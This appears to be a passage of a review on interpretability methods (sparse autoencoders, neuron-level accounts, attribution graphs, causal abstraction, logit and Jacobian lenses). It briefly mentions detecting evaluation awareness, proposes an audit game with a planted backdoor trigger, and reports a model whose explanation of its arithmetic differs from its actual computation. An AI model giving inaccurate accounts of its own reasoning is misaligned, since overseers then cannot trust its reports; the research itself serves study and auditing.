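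The labels caused much of the detection problem. When the researchers used labelled examples to choose the SAE entry for each concept, the AUROC rose to 0.92, although steering did not improve. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used a supervised procedure to both select and relabel entries. These entries steered almost as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that was a reference method in the benchmark. This result supports the dictionaries, which evidently contained useful directions that the original labels had missed. But a researcher who already has labelled examples of a concept can also train a probe or compute a difference of means, so needing those examples removes some of the appeal of SAEs.

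More troublingly, good label scores may not show that an SAE has discovered anything about the model. Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, and in many settings the entries got about the same label scores as those from trained transformers. A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words in the input, so an entry that responds to the word "horse" will get a good label even though the network does nothing useful with that word.

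In February 2026, Anton Korznikov and colleagues published *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which added different controls. They froze parts of the SAE, such as the directions in its dictionary, at random values and trained only the rest.

| Test | Fully trained SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Label quality | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
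| Changing behaviour by editing entries | 0.72 | 0.73 |

They also made artificial activations from features they had chosen themselves. SAEs explained 71% of the variation in these activations but recovered only 9% of the true features. SAEs may do better on real activations, but researchers who study a real model have no list of its true features. They can't check how many an SAE has recovered, so a high percentage of explained variation could falsely reassure them.

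Defenders of SAEs reply that most of these tests measure the wrong thing. Kenny Peng and colleagues (2025), like Nanda, think SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. Probes cannot match SAEs at discovery, because someone has to choose which concept each probe is trained to detect.

Anthropic still uses SAEs to find signs of distress or evaluation awareness in transcripts of its models' behaviour. But an ordinary SAE produces thousands of active entries even for a short transcript, and many of them concern syntax or particular words. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson averaged the activations over each turn of conversation before training an SAE on them. They trained both kinds of SAE on activations from Qwen 2.5 7B and compared them on an exchange in which an assistant wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below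 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's strongest entries concerned digits and arithmetic, while the averaged SAE's strongest entry concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. A judge model chose the averaged SAE's entries over the ordinary ones as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. However, the averaged entries identified the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time, against 95% for the ordinary ones, because they no longer recorded specific words.

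An entry found this way is a lead that an investigator can check with a probe or an intervention. If some of the SAE's features are spurious, the investigator wastes time on them. The features it misses do more harm, because the investigator has no sign that they are missing.

All of this work assumes that concepts correspond to directions. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, challenged this by training a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered towards one task but, added together, steered towards an unrelated one. If each direction stood for one concept, a longer vector would express more of that concept, and the sum of two vectors would express both concepts. Hewitt searched for vectors with these odd properties, so ordinary activations may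 rarely behave this way. The vectors may even work through pathways the model doesn't normally use, like some of the patches that Makelov and colleagues examined. But amplifying an SAE entry to ten times its normal maximum is also an unusual intervention, and researchers can't tell from the entry's label what will happen at that strength.

### Dividing up the weights

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to take apart. *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, November 2025) describes language models trained with nearly all their weights fixed at zero, so each neuron can connect to only a few others. The researchers gave the models simple tasks on Python code and removed the parts each task did not need. The remaining circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

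One task for the sparse models was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit that does this, one neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the answer. A person can follow this computation from beginning to end. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. They are also different models, so a circuit found in one gives at best a guess about how an ordinary model does the same task.

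Parameter decomposition keeps the original model and divides its weights instead of its activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) gives three conditions for the pieces: they must add up to the original weights, as few of them as possible should be necessary to reproduce the network's behaviour on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. For example, a small matrix can split into two pieces:

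[[2, 1], [1, 3]] = [[2, 0], [1, 0]] + [[0, 1], [0, 3]]

On the input (1, 0), the right-hand piece outputs zero and the left-hand piece produces the whole output, while on (0, 1) the reverse holds. The same matrix can be split in infinitely many other ways, most of which need both pieces for both inputs. The method searches for a split like this one, which needs only one piece for each input.

This appeals to people who want to know how a network computes, because the pieces are parts of the mechanism itself, whereas an SAE describes a state the mechanism has produced. In May 2026 Goodfire used a version of the method to decompose the attention layers as well as the MLPs of a language model with 67 million parameters. To decide which pieces an answer depends on, the method removes the others in the most damaging combination it can find. With a gentler test, a piece might look unnecessary only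 because another compensated for its removal. The model was still thousands of times smaller than the ones people most want to understand.

Even when the parts are good, the connections between them can be hard to read. Components communicate through the residual stream, which has far fewer entries than there are components using it. In GPT-2 XL, 307,200 neurons write to a stream with 1,600 entries. Suppose one component writes along w₁ from the earlier example and an unrelated one reads along w₂. The projection of one direction on the other is −0.5, so the weights appear to show a strong inhibitory connection, although the two components may never be active together. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such connections interference weights if they are useless or harmful to the model. To study these weights, they trained a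 one-layer transformer and scored each connection by how much it affected the output and whether it helped. Anthropic had earlier found that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku were never used over millions of tokens.

### Cammarata's case for neurons

Cammarata helped create the evidence for superposition and now thinks the field misread it. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons in the next layer. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata later re-examined the circuit and found that no later neuron reads the combination. The pair never showed another such circuit, and Cammarata knows of no other published example.

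Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape that both have in common, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news site that summarised MIT Technology Review's reporting on the essay.

The essay's general explanation for such neurons is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

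Superposition predicts that a smaller network, short of neurons, will pack more unrelated things into each one, while recursive generalization predicts that its neurons will cover broader but still coherent categories. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes and reports the broader categories, with a single neuron for cars in a small network and neurons for many particular kinds of car in a large one.

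The improvements changed the architecture to help deep layers learn, without altering the model's size or training data. With them, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret, whereas almost none were when researchers first studied the original model. Cammarata blames the earlier difficulty on an architecture that overloaded the last layers and on weak tools for viewing neurons.

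The essay's estimates for language models are preliminary and come from Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign, or "pole", separately.

| Poles of neurons in Qwen3-32B | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

These figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be for an investigator to ignore it. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges this and asks readers not to rely too heavily on the numbers.

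In the companion paper, published in November 2026, Tigges, Cammarata and three colleagues ran more systematic tests on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many small MLPs ("experts") and a router sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero at every token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also grouped each neuron's strong activations by which components caused them and which used them. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

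The researchers then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and gave it to a judge model. Using the description, the judge could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It also predicted the neuron's activation on each token. When the researchers removed a neuron and substituted these predictions where it would have been strongly active, they reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. The descriptions could also be used to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

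However, random text is an easy comparison, because a judge can separate passages about Colorado from random passages without knowing whether the neuron also responds to Utah or to mountains. The substitution test is harder because the guesses have to be accurate enough for the rest of the model to use.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons write to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic judging by its inputs, but its output has a single function, which an existing automatic description of its activations didn't mention. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1%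 or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those represented something related to the fact.

### Objections to the new account

Several prominent researchers were unimpressed by the essay. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University, who helped create AxBench, considers it little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit behind AlgZoo, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression of the field. All three responded before the companion paper appeared, so Potts's complaint is weaker now than it was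 in October.

Hilton's and Cammarata's figures probably measure different things, which would explain why they seem to conflict. Someone could know the main job of 97% of a model's neurons and still be able to explain almost none of its behavior.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether the companion paper's result on sparsity holds in other models. The study allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep at every token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but, because they have so many more, a larger number.

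| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The largest Gemma model had to keep 21.5% of its neurons, while Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% in their experts. That 7.8% excludes an expert that is active on every token. When inneratom-ai counted that expert, the share was 18%, or 12% with a more efficient way of choosing neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent neatness came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens, but inneratom-ai has not run that check on Goodfire's model.

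If 2–4% of the neurons active in the largest Gemma model at each token were as poorly understood as those in Cammarata's estimate, that would be 5,700 to 11,400 neurons per token. But explaining one answer does not require every neuron that helps predict ordinary text. inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing in 2025 that a circuit made of neurons can be both small and faithful.

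The dispute may also be narrower than the essay's title suggests. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, believes that models compress features into overlapping directions (superposition) in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons, because the residual stream needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Linsefors also points out that Goodfire's decomposition had fewer active MLP pieces than there were neurons, when superposition should produce more. If this is right, Cammarata's neurons could be as clean as the essay describes, but researchers would still have to untangle the signals between them.

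### From labels to a computation

Accurate labels for every part of a network would not by themselves explain what the network does. Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113. An investigator could label every neuron in it with the frequency it responds to and still not realise that the network was doing addition. The researchers explained the network by seeing how its parts worked together.

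In a similar example, a circuit in one of OpenAI's weight-sparse models computes how deeply nested a Python list is by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model underestimate the depth, and the model made that mistake when they tested it. A label such as "detects opening brackets" would have been correct, but it would not have led anyone to expect the error.

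Errors in labels also accumulate. If each label is right 95% of the time and an explanation involves 20 neurons, the chance that all 20 labels are right is about 36%, assuming the errors are independent. Investigators can avoid this problem by testing the whole explanation, as Gao and colleagues did, instead of relying on each label's score.

Some of the disagreement could be settled fairly soon. Cammarata's account depends on judgements about which things are related, and people easily find connections after the fact. Raters who don't know where their examples come from could compare passages that activate real neurons with mixtures of passages from two randomly chosen neurons. If they found a single theme in the mixtures nearly as often, the 90% figure would mean little. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test it. The V-shape explanation is even easier to check, using pictures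 of V shapes that contain neither cats nor cars. The prediction about size, which Cammarata has tested on image networks, needs a test on language models of different sizes trained on the same text.

Safety researchers also need to know whether understandable parts help them understand behaviour that does not appear on ordinary text. Average loss is a poor measure of this. Suppose a model's average loss is 2, and zeroing its weak activations removes a rare harmful behaviour, which raises the loss by 10 on one token in a million. The average would rise by 0.0005%, too little to notice. For a better test, researchers could plant a rare trigger in a model and give three groups of investigators equal time to study it, one with neuron descriptions, one with SAE features, and one with only probes and prompts. Each group would have to predict when the model will misbehave, then confirm the mechanism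 by disabling it without damaging anything else.

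## Does the evidence single out one account of a computation?

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that uses diagrams called attribution graphs to trace how a model's parts combine to produce its answer to a single prompt. Some of these graphs correctly predicted how a model would respond when researchers altered its activations. But other researchers showed the same year that many conflicting accounts of what a network computes can pass the tests the field uses to identify the right one.

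### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, began by training a more readable stand-in for a model's MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. It works like an SAE, except that it takes an MLP's input and imitates the MLP's output. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

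a₁ = JumpReLU(E₁x₁), a₂ = JumpReLU(E₂x₂), and so on

imitated output at layer 2 = D₁₂a₁ + D₂₂a₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the residual stream at layers 1 and 2, a₁ and a₂ are the feature activations, and the E and D matrices are learned. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

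The transcoder imitates the MLPs only roughly. When the researchers replaced all the MLPs in a smaller, 18-layer model, its most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of prompts in a test set that excluded the easiest ones. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add back the transcoder's errors as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each position draws on the others, at their values from the original run. The replacement model then gives exactly the original output on that prompt, but possibly by a different mechanism.

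Freezing also makes one feature's influence on another linear. This influence equals the first feature's activation times a fixed weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of the influences on it. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives input from a "Dallas" feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5, a "state" feature with activation 2 and weight 0.3, and an error node that contributes 0.4. The total is 2 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 3, so two-thirds comes from "Dallas", and the 13% from the error node is unexplained.

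Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. To prune it, the researchers score each node's influence on the answer by multiplying the shares along each path from the node to the answer and adding the results. If "Dallas" supplies 67% of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 30% of the input to "Austin", that path adds 0.67 × 0.3 ≈ 0.2 to the score for "Dallas". Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. To test the graph, they suppress or amplify a group in the original model and check whether other features and the answer change as predicted.

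### Dallas and addition

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or it could have memorised a similar sentence. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of both. The paper's graph of the computation contains a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" and another directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected those that promote naming a capital.

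The researchers then took the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain this answer. The swap shows that the model can use the intermediate step, but not how much its normal answer depends on that step rather than on the memorised link. Some other swaps worked only with stronger activations, particularly when the replacement was not a US state.

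For 36 + 59, the graph contains two main paths. In one, which estimates the size of the answer, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. In the other, which handles the last digits, a feature for adding 6 and 9 leads to one for sums that end in 5. The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 but kept the original tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but it did not predict the exact digit both times.

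When asked how it got 95, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published examples as successes, and say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

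Attention accounts for much of what the graphs miss. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" caused this prediction, but not that the model attended to that word because it followed an earlier "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph also did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer. Error nodes can hide just as much. When a prompt used scrambled spelling to disguise a request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

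The intervention tests are also weaker than they may appear. The researchers chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which kept them from fitting the labels to the results, but they usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. Some checks cannot fail, because the procedure fixes activations before the chosen layer in a way that guarantees agreement with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's answer. In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the graphs' estimates of how features influence each other and the measured effects of removing features. Predictions for the whole stand-in were fairly accurate one layer after an intervention, but much worse many layers later.

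The choice of stand-in can change the explanation too. For an analogy about Zagreb and Copenhagen, a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer had a chain of seven Copenhagen features. A graph built from a cross-layer transcoder merged them into features at the first layer. This graph was easier to read but hid a process in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. If those features also reinforce each other in the original model, the simpler graph is wrong about how the model reaches the answer.

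Other groups have since been able to test the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for open-weight models, and Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath present replications and extensions by researchers at five organisations. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread lists later work on attention and on a new type of transcoder. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training cross-layer transcoders, cites further work on tracing attention and Goodfire's replication on a known mechanism.

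Researchers have also extended the graphs to models that handle images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still freezes attention patterns and relies on human experts to derive the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces image generators and compares its graphs with the effects of removing single features. The median correlations were 0.64 and 0.57 for two models, against 0.69 for an earlier model.

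### Two accounts of the same function

Suppose a network receives two inputs, A and B, each either 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. This function is called exclusive or (XOR). One person might describe it as "A or B, but not both", and another as "A without B, or B without A".

| A | B | First account: A or B | First account: both | Second account: A without B | Second account: B without A | Output |
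|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two accounts predict the same output for every input, but their intermediate steps differ, so an investigator might hope to tell them apart by looking inside the network. In causal abstraction, a formal method for attempting this, the investigator treats each account as a small program and looks for a map between the program's steps and the network's activations.

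For the first account, the investigator might propose that certain neurons represent "both". To test this, the investigator runs the network on (1, 1) but gives those neurons the values they had on (1, 0). In the account, "A or B" is still 1 but "both" is now 0, so it predicts that the output will change from 0 to 1. This test is activation patching with a specific prediction for every patch. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the prediction.

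In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. With two hidden layers of three neurons each, it was small enough to search exhaustively. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR correctly on every input with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, or 45,543 in total. They then tested two candidate algorithms using swaps. Both achieved perfect accuracy, with 159 different mappings between them.

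As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one, because many were equally simple.

These counts include the same algorithm assigned to different neurons, as well as different algorithms. XOR also has only four basic inputs, so few inputs could expose a wrong account. Networks trained on several functions at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four functions, which gives some reason to hope that models with more to do are less ambiguous. But the problem remained with harder data, where Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

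### Maps that do the work themselves

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, almost any algorithm for a task can match any network that performs it. The proof assumes that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, and that for any required answer, each layer has an activation that produces it. A sufficiently complex map can identify the input from the activation, run the proposed algorithm itself, and output an activation that makes the network give the right answer. With such a map, a perfect score is not evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

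The researchers showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used sentences such as "John handed something to Mary" and an algorithm that depends on the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on language models with random weights, even though those models could not do the task.

An obvious reply is to restrict the map. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps, accuracy on a 410-million-parameter model rose roughly as the model's ability improved during training, and came close to perfect only at the end. This is much closer to what a useful test should show. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task too. Using only linear maps also means assuming that the model represents the relevant concepts linearly, which is often what researchers want to find out.

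*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can support a false account by using the kind of mixed direction that Makelov and colleagues described. In its example, the map combines a neuron that doesn't affect the model's behaviour with the direction that controls whether a verb is singular or plural, so the subject's gender can appear to control the verb's number. Restricting the map rules out some false explanations, but researchers still have to check the direction it selects.

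### Prediction on new inputs

Another reply is to test an account on examples that played no part in finding it. Sutter and colleagues found that the flexible maps worked on new sentences with names from the training data, but did not work well when the names were new too. A test set therefore has to differ from the training data in ways that matter to the proposed mechanism.

A circuit found on one variant of a task often does not carry over to another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task across three models, and a circuit found on one variant carried over to the other in fewer than half of the pairs. In some pairs, neither circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other variant. A circuit that does not carry over may still be right about the examples used to find it, but it does not explain the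 whole task, since a model can use several mechanisms for what people consider a single task.

A failed prediction can also help narrow a claim. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) examined a network that computes "(first and second) or third" from three true-or-false conditions. One set of activations seemed to represent the final answer, but only about 78% of swaps had the predicted result. In most of the inputs where the account worked, "first and second" was false, so the final answer matched the third condition. The activations may therefore have represented the third condition instead. The researchers also trained a classifier to predict whether the original account would hold for a new input.

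Testing new inputs can't always distinguish between two accounts of a computation. The two accounts of XOR give the same output for every input, so an investigator needs new interventions to tell them apart.

### Prediction under new interventions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple example of how interventions can help. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal components, P and Q, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If an investigator removes either component, the other still gives every answer correctly. The explanations "P is the circuit" and "Q is the circuit" therefore pass the usual test equally well, and they are equally simple.

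Now suppose the input is 0 and the investigator sets P to 1. The network outputs 1, but someone who believes that only Q matters would have predicted 0. Setting Q to 1 refutes the account in which only P matters in the same way, which leaves only the account that includes both components. When one account in the list is exactly right, further tests of this kind can only reduce the number of accounts that fit. In a large network, however, researchers do not know in advance which interventions will distinguish the accounts.

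Two papers suggest that this matters for language models as well as toy networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) identified 20 circuits in a single language model that could each perform the same task, and the set of components shared by all of them shrank as the researchers found more circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different components in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but concluded that the circuits were functionally interchangeable. If so, they are better understood as samples from one redundant mechanism than as rival explanations, and a researcher who reports only one of them describes the model incompletely.

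How redundant a model's circuits are may depend on the question it is answering. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of particular groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. In the same study, setting neurons to zero gave completely different results from replacing the same neurons' activations with values from other inputs, so a result from only one of these methods may reflect the method rather than the circuit.

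### Comparison with random networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found "activity" related to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for testing thousands of locations at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability needs similar controls. Its basic proposal is to run the same analysis on networks that can't contain the mechanism, such as copies of the model with random weights. If B random networks produce k results at least as good as the real one, the p-value is

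p = (1 + k) ÷ (1 + B)

With 100 random networks, three of which match or beat the real result, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

The researchers applied this test to probes for the sentiment of film reviews in BERT. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies. The words in a review often reveal its sentiment, and random networks preserve them. Probes for parts of speech did better than those on the random copies only in the middle layers. In a small Pythia model, the later layers also represented the locations of places clearly better than a version that kept the trained word vectors but randomised the later computation.

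Shuffling is a useful control in some studies but not in others. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, compares each result with untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations, and requires it to exceed 95% of those controls. It rejects the common control of shuffling a concept's values, because every smooth concept passes that test easily. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which tests claims about how models explain themselves, compares a proposed direction with random directions of similar statistical shape and with directions that the same fitting procedure produces from shuffled labels. The shuffled labels were the stricter control and the one that separated real effects from artefacts.

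Controls that use random networks can show that a result depends on what the trained network learned, but they can't distinguish between two accounts that both do better than the random networks. Both accounts of a trained XOR network might pass this test.

Small samples can also cause errors. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) studied how many interventions are needed to support a claim about a mechanism. When the true value was close to the threshold for accepting a claim, estimates from 100 prompts led to a false claim 38% of the time. The study also found that, across ten training runs of a language model, networks with similar accuracy used one, two or at least three attention heads for the same task. Even a well-supported explanation of one model might therefore not apply to another trained in the same way. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026)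 reaches a similar conclusion about models from different families with around a billion parameters. It compares looking for the circuit behind a capability to looking for "the protein for vision", when different groups of animals use different proteins to see.

### Accepting more than one description

Some researchers doubt that an explanation has to be unique, and work on addition gives them some support. Other researchers have described how language models add in terms of waves of different frequencies, much like those in the modular-addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied. Ameisen and colleagues found features for approximate sizes and final digits, which they regard as broadly consistent with the wave account. For example, a feature for sums that end in 5 is active at every tenth number, so it can also be described as a wave with a period of ten. The two accounts describe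 much of the same computation in different ways, although features for numbers that begin with particular digits do not fit the wave account.

The "P only" and "Q only" explanations imply different results when someone intervenes on the network. If P and Q both produced a harmful behaviour, an auditor who had found only P could disable it and see the behaviour continue through Q. But either explanation is enough to predict the network's normal output correctly.

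The same distinction applies to the Dallas example. People can describe the Texas step as a group of features, a direction in the residual stream or a set of neurons, and all three descriptions may be true. Whether the model needs that step is a separate factual question, because the shortcut might be enough by itself. To answer it, researchers would have to block the Texas route without disturbing the shortcut, on many prompts about different cities, and measure how often the model still named the right capital.

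## Can internal states be put into words truthfully?

When researchers use probes, sparse autoencoders or attribution graphs, someone still has to decide what a direction or feature means. Other methods turn an activation directly into words. The simplest produces a ranked list of tokens, and the most ambitious produces several paragraphs. Longer outputs can express more, but they can also include more claims that have no basis in the activation.

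### The logit lens

A transformer normally applies its unembedding matrix, W_U, only after the last layer. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist described in 2020, applies the same matrix to the residual stream h at an earlier layer:

softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here norm is the rescaling step before the unembedding. The result is the prediction the model would make if its remaining layers added nothing.

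*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tries this on a 34-layer Gemma model with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To continue sensibly, the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The lower layers tested gave completions such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

The logit lens needs no training and often works well in late layers. But it assumes every layer represents concepts along the same directions as the final layer. Earlier layers often use different directions, so the readout can be gibberish even when the information is there. The tuned lens is meant to correct for this by learning a linear map for each layer that predicts the model's final output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) found in its comparisons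 that the tuned lens tended to skip ahead to the answer and miss the steps in between.

### The Jacobian lens

That paper, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It stands in for the remaining layers with a matrix that estimates their average effect:

J = average of ∂h_final ÷ ∂h_layer

readout = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

The derivative measures how a tiny change to the residual stream at one layer and position would change the final layer's residual stream, at the same position or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and 1,000 prompts of ordinary text to get one matrix for each layer. If J is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

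Averaging over prompts separates a concept from how the model uses it on a particular prompt. Suppose a small push along a model's "France" direction raises the score of "France" by 1 on every prompt. It also raises the score of the answer by 2, which is "Paris" on a question about the capital, "French" on one about the language, and "euro" on one about the currency. On each prompt alone, the direction seems to stand for the answer. Averaged over all three, the score of "France" rises by 1 and the score of each answer by about 0.67.

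Later positions matter too. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it may retrieve "basketball" long before it uses the word. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, notes that versions of the J-lens limited to a single position did only slightly better than the logit lens. The review also explains why a derivative works better than the tuned lens, which is fitted by regression. If a model is thinking about basketball, the regression predicts what it will probably be thinking about by the final layer, including all the associations it will have added. A derivative measures the effect of a tiny change, which is too small to set off that further processing.

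On the Gemma prompt, the J-lens readout contained "spiders" at layer 21, several layers before the logit lens showed anything similar. To test whether such words matter to the computation, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the strengths of two J-lens directions in an activation without changing the rest of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", but answered "6" after the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant". On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

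Swapping the intermediate step ("spider") took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer ("8"), by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. If the "spider" direction already contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should have worked at the same layers.

### What the J-space carries

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be produced by adding together a few J-lens directions, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. Without these restrictions, any activation could be written as a mixture of J-lens directions, because there is one for each token in the vocabulary, which is more than the residual stream has dimensions. An activation's J-space component is the closest mixture to it that meets the restrictions. These components account for no more than about 10% of the variation in activations.

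The J-space component is small but has a disproportionate effect. The researchers represented concepts without the J-lens, split each representation into its J-space component and the remainder, and made swaps with each part.

| Test | J-space component | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| The model names an item it was told to think of, and the swapped-in item reaches its top five answers | 59% | 5% |
| The model answers a question with an unspoken step, and its answer changes to match the swap | 61% | 28% |

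Most of the remainder's effect also passed through the J-space. When the researchers stopped later layers from writing the concept back into it, the 28% fell to 6%.

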